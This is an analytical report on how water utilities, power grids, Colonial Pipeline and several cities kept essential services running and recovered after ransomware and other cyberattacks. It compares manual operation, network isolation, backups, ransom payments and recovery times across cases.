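| Minot, North Dakota, 14 March 2026 | None reported | About 16 hours |
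| Braham, Minnesota, 27 July 2026 | Plant down for nearly two hours, town supplied from its water tower | Still operating on site about a week later |
| Plymouth, Minnesota, 27 July 2026 | None reported | About a day and a half |

Ransomware hit the SCADA server of Minot's water treatment plant, which supplies about 80,000 people. According to The Record's *North Dakota water treatment plant reports March ransomware attack*, staff unplugged the server and made frequent trips to the gauges to confirm that the water was safe and the storage tanks kept their pressure. StateScoop's *Water treatment plant in North Dakota suffered ransomware attack* adds that staff already read some gauges by hand, so they only had to do a familiar job more often. They relied on manual readings for 16 hours, until the city installed a replacement server. More than two weeks after the attack, the plant was still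 using an old server while staff prepared a new one.

Accounts of the Arkansas City attack differ on whether the plant had to switch to manual operation. In its first statement, reported in Cowley Post's *Cybersecurity incident Sunday at AC water treatment plant prompts precautions*, the city described the switch as a precaution. A day later, the city manager said that the attack had disabled the plant's control systems and involved a ransom request, according to Mondaq. Both accounts could be true if staff first switched to be safe and then found that they couldn't easily switch back.

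Attacks on 26 and 27 July 2026 hit more than 30 Minnesota water systems. They were probably not ransomware, since no one has reported a ransom demand. Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*, report that most of the confirmed attacks involved technology for monitoring and controlling equipment remotely. That is probably why so few residents noticed, since crews who could reach a pump could generally still run it.

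Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, lost its well and its treatment plant. MSW Magazine (2026) reported that crews regained manual control in just under two hours. The city then disconnected the plant from the internet. The mayor said in the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) that, a week later, the city's two public works employees could change the treatment only by going to the plant.

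In Plymouth, a Minneapolis suburb of about 80,000, 14 lift stations, which pump sewage up so that it can flow on downhill, went offline at about 12:30 a.m. on 27 July. The city also lost pressure readings from two water towers. In CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026), public works director Michael Thompson says the city disconnected its systems from outside networks and "went to a full manual operation". He said sewage could have backed up into basements if the stations had stopped pumping unnoticed. Crews restored the connections on Tuesday afternoon and watched the system overnight, according to the City of Plymouth's *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026). They were still making extra checks by hand a week later.

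These cases are fairly encouraging, but most of the evidence comes from city officials, who want to reassure residents. At least one outcome was worse. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) includes Clayton County, Georgia, among the places affected that week. The county told residents to boil their water for a short time after a pump station failed in the middle of the night.

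### What limits manual operation

Stored water gives operators time to react. A town of 1,700 people who each use 100 gallons a day draws about 7,100 gallons an hour, so 100,000 gallons of usable storage would last about 14 hours. These are round numbers, not Braham's own, but they suggest why the town could manage a two-hour stoppage but not a two-day one.

Staffing becomes the main limit after the first day or so. Suppose a crew needs v minutes for each visit, including the drive, and someone has to see each of n sites every T minutes. The utility then needs at least

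k = nv/T

crews on duty at all times. With 14 lift stations, 20 minutes per visit and a visit every two hours, k is 2.3, so the utility needs three crews. A week has 168 hours, and an employee who works 40 of them covers less than a quarter. Even if each crew is only one person, the utility needs about 13 people. A city can manage that for a day and a half with overtime, but few small cities could do it for a month.

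Larger networks are much harder to run this way. Maroochy Shire in Australia had 142 sewage pumping stations when a contractor's former site supervisor sabotaged their controls in 2000. On the same assumptions, the shire would have needed 24 crews, or about 100 people. The pumps began to malfunction in late January, but investigators did not conclude until March that a person was responsible, according to Hassanzadeh and colleagues. The sabotage released nearly a million litres of raw sewage into a river, parks and residential grounds.

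Water quality is harder to manage by hand than water levels. An instrument can measure chlorine continuously, but a worker taking samples might measure it every few hours, and a dosing fault could go unnoticed in between. Operators may also need documents stored on the affected computers. In February 2019, ransomware locked staff at a Colorado water district out of their technical data for a few weeks. Daily operations continued, but repairing a broken pump without its drawings and settings would presumably have been slow.

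### Ukraine's grid in 2015

The best-known manual recovery of a power grid followed sabotage, not ransomware. On 23 December 2015, attackers struck three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies within 30 minutes and cut off about 225,000 customers. The attackers had started studying the companies' systems about six months earlier, according to the law firm Hunton.

SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reports that one of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, had 30 substations disconnected for three hours. Operators had to switch to manual mode to restore power. Closing a breaker takes moments once someone is there, so much of the delay in such a recovery probably comes from finding out what has happened and getting crews to the substations.

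The companies took far longer to recover their automation than to restore power. NDTV reported that the affected sites were still "under constrained operations" more than two months later, roughly 500 times the length of the blackout. A recovery curve for electricity supply would have returned to 1 that evening, while one for remote control would have stayed below 1 into late February.

Customers would hardly have noticed the difference on an ordinary day, but a utility that has restored its supply by hand is still less able to cope with the next emergency. Working automation lets a control room reroute power around a damaged line in minutes. Without it, the company may have to send a crew to each substation, so a winter storm during those two months could have caused much longer blackouts than usual.

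Manual mode also doesn't replace all of a grid's automation. Devices called protective relays open a breaker within a fraction of a second when a line short-circuits, faster than any crew could react. If attackers disabled the relays as well, operating the breakers by hand could endanger the equipment and the crew.

### Why Fort Scott's plant kept running

The simplest way to avoid manual operation is to keep intruders from reaching the controls. Riviera Beach and Fort Scott, Kansas, had very different results.

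Ransomware entered Riviera Beach, a city of 35,000, when a police department employee opened an infected email. It spread through the city's offices to the water utility, where it disabled the computers that controlled the pumping stations and water-quality testing. Staff had to take samples by hand. The council authorised its insurer to pay the attackers 65 bitcoins, then worth about $600,000, but the encrypted data was still inaccessible on 20 June, three weeks after the attack. The city's website and email were fully working before its pump stations were.

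Fort Scott's control systems kept running through the August 2026 attack because they were isolated from the office network. The freshwater facility lost some machines, which Topping describes as noncritical, but these were on the office network. A single utility can therefore have computers on both networks, and each computer's exposure depends on which one it is connected to. During the recovery, the city divided its office network so that it could cut off individual sites in future.

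A plant with its own network cables may still depend on the city's other systems. Its operators may log in through the city's identity system, or its server may share a physical machine with the payroll software, so a citywide shutdown can stop the plant's controls too. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) therefore distinguishes physical separation, where the control network shares no active equipment with other networks, from isolation, where operators can disconnect the control network and keep working. Fort Scott's controls passed a fairly short test of isolation, since the city restored its other systems in five days.

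Office systems can also matter to a utility for business reasons. Middletown, Ohio, supplied water for five months without being able to bill for it, but the operator of Colonial Pipeline stopped fuel deliveries in 2021 after ransomware hit its office systems.

### What governments advise

In 2025, four US agencies, including the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency, told infrastructure operators to practise running their equipment by hand. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* says operators should routinely test manual controls, software backups and standby systems. It also recommends separating office and control networks and removing control equipment from the public internet. That last step might have stopped some of the Minnesota attacks, because the attackers seem to have looked for exposed devices with weak or no protection.

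CISA went further in May 2026 with an initiative called CI Fortify. According to SecurityWeek, the agency is asking operators to prepare to deliver essential services in isolation for weeks or months. On 28 July, the day after the Minnesota attacks, the Australian Signals Directorate published a detailed guide to isolation with CISA and the British and Canadian cybersecurity agencies.

The guide tells operators to identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service, decide how much water or power their most important customers need, and map every connection to the outside. It then tells them to prepare to cut those connections in stages. In the guide's example, an invented electricity company first blocks access for staff working remotely, then remote access from its own premises, then all links to office systems. Next it cuts its less important links to other control networks,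 and finally isolates its vital systems completely. The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage.

The guide recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, because a partial test can miss a dependency. It also warns that many utilities may need the same contractors, fuel and treatment chemicals in a crisis. Isolated systems miss security updates, and staff may still infect them with a USB stick. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* tells water utilities to keep a paper copy of the plan in case ransomware encrypts the server where it is stored.

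Utilities should practise both isolation and manual operation because they solve different problems. An isolated plant can keep running on its own controllers if they are sound. If an intruder has already changed a controller's program, disconnecting the plant stops new commands but leaves the altered program running, so staff need to use the hand switches.

The advice is sensible, but many of the utilities that need it may be unable to follow it. The isolation guide is written for governments and large organisations, and a town with two public works employees can't staff a plant for months the way a large utility can. Many small utilities may not even see the advice. WaterISAC, which passes security warnings to water utilities, has about 400 members in a country with more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, according to McLaughlin.

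### Are older plants more resilient?

Some operators avoid automation on purpose. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had kept remote access out of his wastewater system because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise. This is a reasonable choice because it leaves attackers no remote connection to use. Minot's experience partly supports it, since staff there already read gauges as part of their routine.

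But an old plant can still be complicated. Many utilities have decades-old control equipment that is connected to the internet and hard to update. A Riviera Beach council member blamed outdated hardware for the city's vulnerability, and the city spent more than $900,000 on new computers after the attack. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also describe an American utility, under the pseudonym Kemuri Water Company, where one outdated computer ran the valve and flow controls and was connected to the customer payment website. Intruders got in through the website and changed chemical and flow settings. Some staff had already noticed valves moving for no apparent reason.

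Automation also catches faults that people would miss. On 11 July 2026, about two weeks before the Minnesota attacks, Maple Plain lost water pressure and had to issue a boil-water advisory. The City of Maple Plain's *July 11, 2026 Water Incident After Action Report* (2026) attributes the incident to a failed radio link between the water tower and the treatment plant, and to alarms that someone had disabled. When the cyberattack affected the city's automated controls on 27 July, staff knew about it early that morning and kept the water running. The ordinary fault did more harm than the attack, probably because staff didn't learn of it in time. A plant with no remote monitoring would face that risk every night it was unstaffed.

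Even working hand controls are only useful if staff know how to operate them. Bonnie Keeler, who directs the University of Minnesota's Water Resources Center, says that many cities have an ageing workforce and struggle to compete for engineers and IT staff. New employees who have only used a screen may not know how a pump sounds when it is running dry or how far to open a valve.

Manual control also depends on the equipment surviving the attack. Chris Hughes, a water operator in Vermont, told McLaughlin that talks with security experts had made him consider whether an attacker could burst a pipe by making the pressure fluctuate. Operators couldn't fix a burst pipe by switching to manual control, and repairs could depend on spare parts and contractors. Braham's officials said that the attack had not damaged their plant, and none of the other cities in the table reported broken pumps or pipes.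 These cities' short recoveries are therefore weak evidence of how a city would recover from an attack meant to destroy equipment.

The cases are too few, and differ too much in the attack, system size and staffing, to compare old and new plants fairly. Working manual controls and practised operators seem to matter more than the plant's age. A city can have both in a modern plant if it pays for switches that bypass the controllers and gives staff regular time to practise with them.

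## Colonial Pipeline: why the fuel stopped and how it restarted

Minot and Plymouth kept water and sewage moving after attacks on the systems that ran their pumps. Colonial Pipeline, a fuel carrier based in Georgia, stopped pumping for more than five days in May 2021 after ransomware encrypted its office systems, even though it had no confirmed damage to its control systems. The pipeline seems to have stayed shut because of doubts about the control systems and a dependence on office software.

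Colonial operates the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the United States by volume. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, described the system to Congress a month after the attack in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021). It runs more than 5,500 miles, from 29 refineries on the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor, and can carry over 100 million gallons of gasoline, diesel, jet fuel and heating oil a day, nearly half the fuel the East Coast uses. Colonial moves fuel owned by other companies to about 260 delivery points in 13 states and Washington, D.C.

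### From the ransom note to the restart

The intruders, a criminal group called DarkSide, got in through an old remote-access account that Colonial no longer meant to use and that required only a password. They copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours, according to the chairman's opening remarks in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), the transcript of a hearing on 8 June 2021. Most of the dates below come from that hearing and from Blount's written testimony.

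| Date in 2021 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May, just before 5 a.m. | 0 | An employee finds a ransom note on an office system and alerts the control centre |
| 7 May, 5:55 to 6:10 a.m. | 0 | Controllers shut down the whole pipeline |
| 7 May, later | 0 | Colonial calls the FBI, hires the security firm Mandiant and starts running some local lines by hand |
| 7 May, evening | 0 | Blount decides to negotiate with the attackers |
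| 8 May | 1 | Colonial's negotiators pay 75 bitcoins, worth about $4.4 million |
| 12 May, evening | 5 | Colonial begins returning all its lines to service |
| 7 June | 31 | The Justice Department announces that it has recovered 63.7 of the bitcoins |
| Week of 8 June | About 32 | Seven finance systems are coming back online |

Blount told the senators that hurricanes sometimes closed part of the pipeline, but that Colonial had shut down the whole system only once before, for a couple of hours, as a precaution when computer clocks rolled over to the year 2000.

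### Why an attack on office systems stopped the fuel

Blount's main explanation was that controllers stopped the pipeline to help keep the malicious software from reaching the control network. This can't be the whole explanation, because stopping pumps doesn't keep software from spreading. Disconnecting the networks does, and Rob Portman, the committee's senior Republican, said that Colonial had disconnected its control systems and that this had made the pipeline unusable. Blount's written testimony partly supports Portman's account, describing employees collecting readings by hand while the control network was "not visible".

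Colonial's control network apparently couldn't run in isolation in May 2021. Otherwise, the company could have cut the links to its offices and kept pumping, at least until investigators found a reason to stop.

Blount also feared that the intruders had already reached the controls. An intruder who could change pressures or flows might damage the line or cause a spill. Colonial did not know on the first morning whether the intruders had reached the controls, and Blount thought it probably didn't know for days. By the June hearing, Mandiant had found no evidence that they had. Blount told the senators that even a 1% chance would have justified the shutdown.

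His claim depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that intruders control the equipment, H the harm to expect from running it if they do, and c the cost of each day without fuel. A shutdown lasting t days is worthwhile if

pH > ct.

If p is 1%, H has to be more than 100 times the cost of the shutdown. That seems plausible for an hour's stop, because a rupture could kill people and few customers would notice such a short interruption. Five and a half days is 132 times as long, and c also rises as customers' stocks run down. Meanwhile, p should fall as investigators check more of the control network. Stopping at 5:55 a.m. is therefore much easier to defend than staying stopped for days would be if doubt about the controls were the only reason.

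Colonial also had to consider the possibility of a physical attack. Its employees drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect the pipeline, over five times its length, and the company doubled its surveillance flights. They found no damage. This concern could explain some of the caution during the restart, but it does little to explain the original shutdown. Controllers acted within about an hour of learning of a ransom note on an office computer, which was little evidence of physical sabotage.

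Colonial's need for its office systems better explains the length of the outage. Blount said the company spent the first week restoring the critical office systems it needed to bring the pipeline back safely. He didn't name them, but they may have included software for scheduling and tracking deliveries. Colonial carries other people's fuel to 260 places, so even with working pumps and valves, it couldn't deliver the right product to the right customer without knowing whose fuel was where.

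Some press reports at the time gave a simpler explanation, that Colonial stopped the pipeline because it couldn't bill its customers. According to testimony at the hearing, seven finance systems had been down since the morning of the attack and were only coming back in the week of 8 June, almost four weeks after the pipeline restarted. Colonial could evidently pump fuel without those seven, but they may not have included the main billing system, so billing could still have been one of several reasons for the shutdown.

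Colonial's rules also made stopping easy, because everyone in the company, from Blount to the workers in the field, had the authority to stop work if they thought the system was unsafe. The rule makes sense for a business that handles flammable liquids, since an employee who has to ask permission may ask too late. But it means that one person's reasonable doubt can stop the flow, and restarting it then requires evidence that satisfies many people.

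Colonial shut down the pipeline without a government order. Drew Lohoff, the company's director of government affairs, later said it had acted only "out of an abundance of caution", as Soraghan (2022) reported in *Colonial fights charges of 'ad hoc' response to pipeline hack*.

### What the ransom bought

In their ransom note, the attackers demanded $4.8 million, rising later to $9.6 million, according to Colonial's written answers to senators in the 2021 edition of the Senate committee's *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*. When Blount decided to negotiate, the company didn't know how much of its network the attack had affected. He said he paid to have every possible tool for restarting the pipeline.

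The payment bought a decryption tool that only partly worked. The Wall Street Journal had reported early on that the tool wasn't effective. Blount disputed this at the hearing, saying Colonial had used it and that it worked "to some degree", but conceded it wasn't perfect. He referred senators to Mandiant for details of how much it had helped in the first days.

Colonial also had good backups. In its written answers, the company called them critical to a quick recovery and said they let it start restoring important systems within hours of containing the attack. Blount told the senators that responders still needed days to work through the backups. Both statements can be true, because restoring the first server takes much less time than checking and restoring all the servers. The backups probably helped more than the decryption tool, since Colonial described them much more favorably, but nobody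 has published a list of which systems each one restored.

Blount couldn't have known this on the first evening. Attackers often compromise backups, so a victim has good reason to doubt its own until it tests them. The payment was a kind of insurance. Colonial's revenue in 2021 was about $1.3 billion, or $3.6 million a day, so a decryption tool that shortened the outage by about 30 hours could have saved as much revenue as the $4.4 million ransom. The break-even time would be shorter if it included the public's losses.

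This calculation leaves out the harm to future victims, since paying a ransom can make attacks on others more likely. The FBI discourages ransom payments because they reward the gangs. Blount nevertheless defended paying as the right way to end the fuel shortages, Tucker and Fox (2021) reported in *Colonial Pipeline CEO will testify before the Senate on ransomware hack*.

Colonial couldn't have counted on the government recovering 85% of the bitcoins, so the recovery doesn't settle whether paying the ransom was right. The company gave the FBI details of the attackers' bitcoin wallet on Saturday afternoon, the day after the attack, and believed its cooperation had helped. Victims who report a payment late, or whose attackers move the money quickly, are less likely to get any of it back.

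### Moving fuel by hand

Colonial returned some local lines to manual operation within hours of the shutdown. Blount told the Senate that the company ran these small portions of the pipeline to ease the shortage, but he didn't say how much fuel they carried.

His operations team discussed running the whole system by hand and concluded that repairing the critical office systems would be quicker. A rough staffing estimate suggests why. Keeping one person at each of the 260 delivery points around the clock would take about 1,090 people working 40 hours a week, and Colonial had about 950 employees in all. Even with 12-hour shifts every day, it would take 520 people, more than half the company, not counting anyone needed at the pump stations. Colonial could have served fewer points, and some might not have needed constant attention, but a company of this size couldn't have run the entire system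 by hand for long.

Colonial was also short of people with experience running the pipeline manually. Blount said that many of them had retired or soon would, and that Colonial managed what it did in May because a few were still there. Large companies can evidently lose these skills too. Colonial had more than 100 IT employees and had spent over $200 million on its IT systems in five years, which no small water utility could match, but it still couldn't quickly replace retired operators.

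Field employees also manually kept the stopped pipeline under pressure and watched its gauges, which probably saved time because a pressurized line can restart much sooner. Fuel moving at five miles an hour takes more than 12 days to cover 1,500 miles, but the pipe stayed full along the whole route, and a terminal near the end of a full line can receive fuel soon after the pumps start.

It isn't clear how much of the restart was manual. In his written testimony, Blount described an effort to restore the full control network before all the lines began returning on 12 May. The pipeline safety regulator later criticised the company's preparations for a "manual restart". Colonial may have used both methods, with employees at some sites confirming or making changes that controllers would normally make from a screen.

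### The pipeline, the filling stations and the offices

Colonial's pipeline outage was shorter than either of the other disruptions that followed from the attack.

| What stopped | Approximate duration | What marked its end |
|---|---|---|
| The full pipeline | 5.5 days | Lines began returning on the evening of 12 May |
| Normal supply at filling stations | Longer than the pipeline outage for many stations | Each station received fuel and demand settled |
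| Office systems | More than a month | Some finance systems were only returning in the week of 8 June |

The 5.5 days run only until lines began to return, and the pipeline may have taken longer to meet all its scheduled deliveries.

The shutdown kept up to about 550 million gallons of fuel out of the system, minus whatever the local lines carried. Drivers then made the shortage worse. Representative Bennie Thompson, who chaired the House committee investigating the attack, blamed panic buying for shortages in the Southeast in *Hearing Statement of Chairman Bennie G. Thompson* (2021). Senator Josh Hawley said nearly 16,000 filling stations ran out of fuel. Blount described people fighting in queues and filling rubbish bags with gasoline.

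A simple example shows how much fuel panic buying can take. Suppose drivers normally fill up every ten days, when their tanks are a quarter full. The average tank is then five-eighths full. If everyone tops up at once, they buy three-eighths of a tank each, which is five days' normal sales. Colonial carried about 45% of the East Coast's fuel, so its 5.5-day shutdown withheld about 2.5 days of the region's consumption. On these assumptions, topping up could take about twice as much fuel from filling stations as the shutdown withheld.

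Panic buying can therefore empty stations even where a terminal still has fuel, because trucks can't deliver five days' supply in an afternoon. To address this bottleneck, federal agencies temporarily let truck drivers work longer hours and carry heavier loads. The shortage outlasted the shutdown at stations that had run dry, because they had no fuel until a truck reached them.

The backlog formula would exaggerate how long a shortage like this lasts, as it did for Baltimore's property sales. A pipeline with 10% spare capacity would need 55 days to make up for 5.5 days without deliveries. But much of the fuel missing from stations was in people's cars, and drivers with full tanks don't need to buy more for a while. Others cancelled trips and never needed the fuel. Shortages were worst in Georgia, the Carolinas and southern Virginia, according to Soraghan. Places further north probably had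 more fuel arriving by ship.

Colonial was still repairing its office systems after the pipeline restarted. Blount told the Senate that recovering from a cyberattack takes many months, and that some other victims had told Colonial it took them years. A table of services like Dallas's would have shown Colonial as badly damaged in early June, when its pipeline had been carrying fuel for almost four weeks. The date when the fuel moved again matters far more to the public, but the missing finance systems still meant extra work for the company and possibly left it less able to cope if something else went wrong.

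### The dispute over manual operation

On 5 May 2022, the federal Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) accused Colonial of failures in managing its control rooms and proposed penalties of $986,400. The most important allegation was that Colonial had not tested an adequate internal communication plan for operating the pipeline manually. The agency argued that this left the company unprepared for a manual restart and made the fuel shortage worse.

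Manual operation depends on a communication plan. Control room operators can normally see the pressure along a line and start or stop distant pumps. If their screens fail, workers at each site have to report readings and receive instructions by phone or radio. They need to know whom to call, in what order to act and what to do if nobody answers. Starting a pump against a valve that another crew has closed can raise the pressure dangerously.

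The two sides argued the case at a four-hour hearing in Kansas City on 30 November 2022. PHMSA's lawyer, Joseph Hainline, called Colonial's preparations a "bare-bones plan" and argued that each control room needed its own test. Colonial's lawyer, Catherine Little, replied that the rules didn't require separate tests and gave operators leeway in how to comply.

Colonial said it had one plan for the whole system and had tested it in actual events. Real events are in some ways better tests than drills, because nobody can schedule them conveniently or skip the difficult parts. But the company's earlier shutdowns were mostly partial. During a hurricane, controllers could presumably still see the unaffected lines and use their normal systems, so the event would not show whether all the control rooms could manage without their screens at once. Even if the plan is good, testing it in one control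 room doesn't show that the phones, contact lists and staff in another are ready.

Colonial also relied on agency guidance, arguing that operators who don't intend to run their pipelines manually may plan only for a safe shutdown. This is a reasonable legal argument if the guidance says so, since a regulator shouldn't punish a company for following its advice. But it fits less well with what Colonial did in May 2021 when customers needed fuel. Whatever the company had intended beforehand, Blount said it "took steps to continue to move product manually where we could" and was running some lines by hand within hours.

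In *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*, Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that advises energy companies, questioned whether forcing an operator to run a pipeline manually would serve the rules' safety purpose when the operator would rather assess the situation first. The concern is fair, because tired crews working from paper might make mistakes that automatic controls would prevent, and a regulator responsible for safety shouldn't push a company to take that risk just to keep gasoline cheap. But a tested plan doesn't oblige anyone to use it, and it makes manual operation safer if managers choose it anyway, as Colonial's did.

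PHMSA's claim about the shortage is harder to support. If the critical office systems were the main obstacle, a better communication plan would not have repaired them any sooner. It might have let Colonial run more local lines by hand or restart some of them a few hours earlier. Nobody seems to have estimated how much extra fuel this would have delivered, so the plan's effect could have ranged from negligible to a noticeable easing of the shortage in a few cities.

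Colonial also accused PHMSA of using a control-room rule to enforce cybersecurity, which other parts of the government oversee. Hainline answered that PHMSA did not blame the company for the attack, and that the rule existed for situations like the one that followed the attack. The penalty may have been too high. Colonial said it was 37 times the only other penalty PHMSA had sought under the rule, and Hainline conceded that PHMSA had miscounted earlier violations when setting the amount.

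Larry White, the official presiding over the hearing, was due to make a recommendation in 2023. Soraghan wrote before any ruling, so the agency's claims in that account are allegations.

### Stopping safely and keeping going

Colonial's controllers shut down the whole pipeline in about 15 minutes, and the company reported no damage to it. But Colonial would have needed different preparations to keep delivering fuel under the same conditions.

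| | Stopping safely | Running by hand |
|---|---|---|
| People | The control-room staff on duty, then crews to watch the gauges | Trained crews at every active site, in shifts |
| Information | Pressures and valve positions | Those readings, plus flows, tank levels and delivery orders |
| Main risk | Customers run out of fuel | A mistake damages the line or causes a spill |
| A useful test | A shutdown drill | Several shifts of deliveries without the usual software |

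A shutdown drill can succeed without testing anything in the right-hand column, so a company that has only practised stopping may be very safe and still be unable to serve its customers for a week.

Some systems can't be stopped safely. A fuel line can sit full and under pressure while crews inspect it, but a city that stops pumping water may soon have to tell residents to boil it, and an emergency dispatch centre can't stop answering calls. Shutting down Colonial's pipeline probably made the pipe itself safer, but the pipeline also supplied airports, ambulances and other emergency services, so the shutdown created a new risk to the public that grew each day it lasted. Blount said that ambulances and first responders were his main concern on the first day.

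Chiu advises factories to begin with the smallest useful job they can do safely. That advice would also suit a pipeline company, which doesn't need to prepare to run everything by hand. Colonial could choose a few lines that serve airports or cities with little fuel in storage, list the people, readings and office records that each line needs, and practise running them without the usual software. The local lines it ran in May 2021 suggest this is feasible on a small scale. Blount told the senators that the company would look at its capacity to operate manually.

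Cities can also prepare for a supplier that chooses to stop by storing fuel for their own vehicles, though they can't control when a pipeline restarts. A full 20,000-gallon depot would last ten days for a fleet that uses 2,000 gallons a day, which is longer than Colonial's shutdown. If the depot were only half full when the shutdown began, the fuel would run out on the fifth day, just before the pipeline restarted.

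## What separates fast recoveries from slow ones

Colonial Pipeline had fuel moving again in less than six days, while some of Hackney's services took more than a year to return to normal. Officials often credit a quick recovery to good backups or blame a slow one on old software, usually based on their own case alone. Comparing cases gives a rough test of these explanations.

### Seventeen attacks compared

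Many of the cases so far are well known because they went badly. Adding Oakland, Foster City and four small cities hit between August and October 2026 makes the sample a little more typical.

Ransomware hit Oakland, California, on 8 February 2023, and the city declared a state of emergency. The attackers published more than 600 gigabytes of confidential data. The US Homeland Security Digital Library's timeline, *City of Oakland Ransomware Attack*, cites a city statement that all systems had recovered by May.

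Foster City, California, which has about 33,000 residents, detected ransomware on 19 March 2026 and took most of its systems offline as a precaution (Foster City, 2026). Phones and email returned on 27 March (McMenamin, 2026). By 3 April the city was again handling permits and recreation sign-ups, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. In mid-April staff could use both programs, but residents still couldn't reach them online, a city spokesman told the newspaper.

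Lancaster, Ohio, a city of about 42,000 people, had recovered roughly 90% of its data and programs after three weeks. Some of the rest might never return because of security concerns, Topping reported. Nearby Circleville had restored its systems by 26 August 2026 without paying a ransom, according to DysruptionHub's *Circleville, Ohio, restores city systems after ransomware incident*. The start date of the Circleville attack is uncertain. The article gives 6 August, based on an alert that DysruptionHub later attributed to Lancaster. A community group gives 14 August.

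Norcross, Georgia, a city of about 19,000, disclosed on 31 August that ransomware had hit it on 1 August. Most systems were working by the time of the disclosure, but DysruptionHub's *Ransomware disrupts municipal systems in Norcross, Georgia* (2026) noted that the city didn't say which ones weren't. Vicksburg, Mississippi, shut down its computers without giving a start date or an expected end date, according to Topping's *City of Vicksburg, Mississippi, shuts down computers after ransomware attack* (2026).

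The table is ordered roughly from the shortest known outage to the longest. Days count from the attack, except in Saint Paul, where they count from the network shutdown. "Most services" means at least half were back or officials said most were. "Over" means recovery was unfinished at the last dated update, and a question mark means the point is unclear.

| Place and date | First critical service | Most services | Last public service | Backups | Protective shutdown | Ransom paid |
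|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Scott, August 2026 | Police systems never lost | 5 | 5 | Survived | Yes | ? |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Same day, some lines by hand | 5.5 | 5.5 for fuel, over 32 for offices | Survived | Yes | Yes |
| Circleville, August 2026 | ? | 12 to 20 | 12 to 20 | ? | Affected systems | No |
| Nevada, August 2025 | Payroll never missed | 19 | 27 | Deleted or degraded | Affected systems | No |
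| Lancaster, August 2026 | 911 never lost | By 22 | Over 22 | ? | Yes | ? |
| Riviera Beach, May 2019 | ? | ? | Over 22 | ? | ? | Yes |
| Foster City, March 2026 | 911, within hours | By 25 | Over 25 | ? | Yes | ? |
| Norcross, August 2026 | ? | By 30 | Over 30 | ? | ? | ? |
| Baltimore, May 2019 | 13, property sales by hand | By 34 | Over 34 | ? | ? | No |
| Atlanta, March 2018 | ? | ? | 81 or later | ? | Yes | No |
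| Saint Paul, July 2025 | 8, police car computers | By 86 | Over 86 | Survived offline | Yes | No |
| Oakland, February 2023 | ? | ? | 82 to 112 | ? | ? | ? |
| Dallas, May 2023 | 8, dispatch | 22 | 51 to 121 | ? | Yes | ? |
| Suisun City, August 2026 | Same day, 911 through the county | 46 | Over 100 | ? | Yes | ? |
| Middletown, August 2025 | ? | ? | 152 | ? | ? | ? |
| Hackney, October 2020 | ? | ? | Over 440 | 10% deleted | ? | ? |
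| Vicksburg, about October 2026 | 911 never lost | ? | ? | ? | Yes | ? |

The state of the backups is clear in only five of the 17 cases, and whether the ransom was paid is clear in only seven. That's too few cases to prove that any one factor speeds recovery, but enough to show where some popular explanations fail.

### Backups

The table only partly supports the claim that resilient backups determine whether an attack is a temporary disruption or a prolonged emergency. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, made that claim after the Foster City attack, in *Security Leaders Share Thoughts on Foster City Cyberattack* (Sutherland, 2026). Fort Scott and Colonial had the shortest outages, and both had usable backups. But Saint Paul, which had clean offline copies, took more than three times as long as Nevada, which had lost at least some of its backups. Hackney lost only a tenth of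 its backup and had one of the slowest recoveries on record.

Good backups can also let a city restore service before it is safe to do so. *Holy Moly*, a University of Houston paper on municipal ransomware, describes an attack on Colorado's transport department in February 2018 (Ocampo and Bronk, 2021). The department trusted its backups, refused to pay and had its system working again in about a week. But its security team had cleaned only the immediate area of the infection, so the attackers still had a foothold, and the systems failed again. Colorado declared an emergency and brought in about half a dozen National Guard specialists, who helped plan a broader recovery that succeeded.

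Backups probably matter most for avoiding permanent loss. SOCRadar's *U.S. State and Local Government Under Ransomware* (2026), a security vendor's analysis, describes a February 2025 attack on Mission, Texas, that encrypted the backup servers along with the rest of the network. The city lost access to birth certificates, police reports and contracts, and officials moved to declare a disaster. A city whose backups are encrypted may never get its records back.

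### Old software and city size

Officials in slow recoveries often blame old technology. When Oakland announced $10 million over two years for IT specialists and stronger systems, Mayor Sheng Thao said that critical infrastructure had been neglected "for too long". This explanation is plausible, because an old program may need an operating system that is no longer safe to run, and its supplier may no longer exist. Saint Paul permanently lost many old applications, and Dallas retired more than 100 damaged servers.

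It's still hard to tell how much old software slows recovery, because cities that recover quickly rarely discuss the age of theirs. Fort Scott's software could be as old as Oakland's. Blaming neglected equipment also helps a mayor justify a bigger budget, so that explanation is likely to come up whether or not it's correct.

Small cities do seem to recover somewhat sooner than large ones, but there are clear exceptions. Suisun City is small but was still recovering after more than 100 days, while Dallas had half its affected services back in 22. A simple estimate helps explain the overlap. If n machines each need h hours of work, and s technicians each work w hours a day, the work takes

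T = nh/(sw) days.

Doubling both the machines and the technicians leaves T unchanged. Dallas had about 70 machines for each member of its IT staff, the same ratio as a town with 70 computers and one technician. The town has fewer systems that depend on one another, but its technician can't be an expert in all of them or work around the clock. SOCRadar cites a survey by the security company KnowBe4 in which more than 80% of state and local bodies had fewer than five cybersecurity staff, including some with thousands of employees.

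### Plans, contracts and outside help

Ocampo and Bronk provide the best evidence on planning, from an attack on 22 Texas municipalities in August 2019. The places hit hardest typically had little or no incident response plan. One small town without a clear plan couldn't take payments or issue official documents for two weeks, and improvised a response with residents and local computer repair shops. The city of Borger, which faced a $2.5 million ransom demand, recovered more easily because it had backups.

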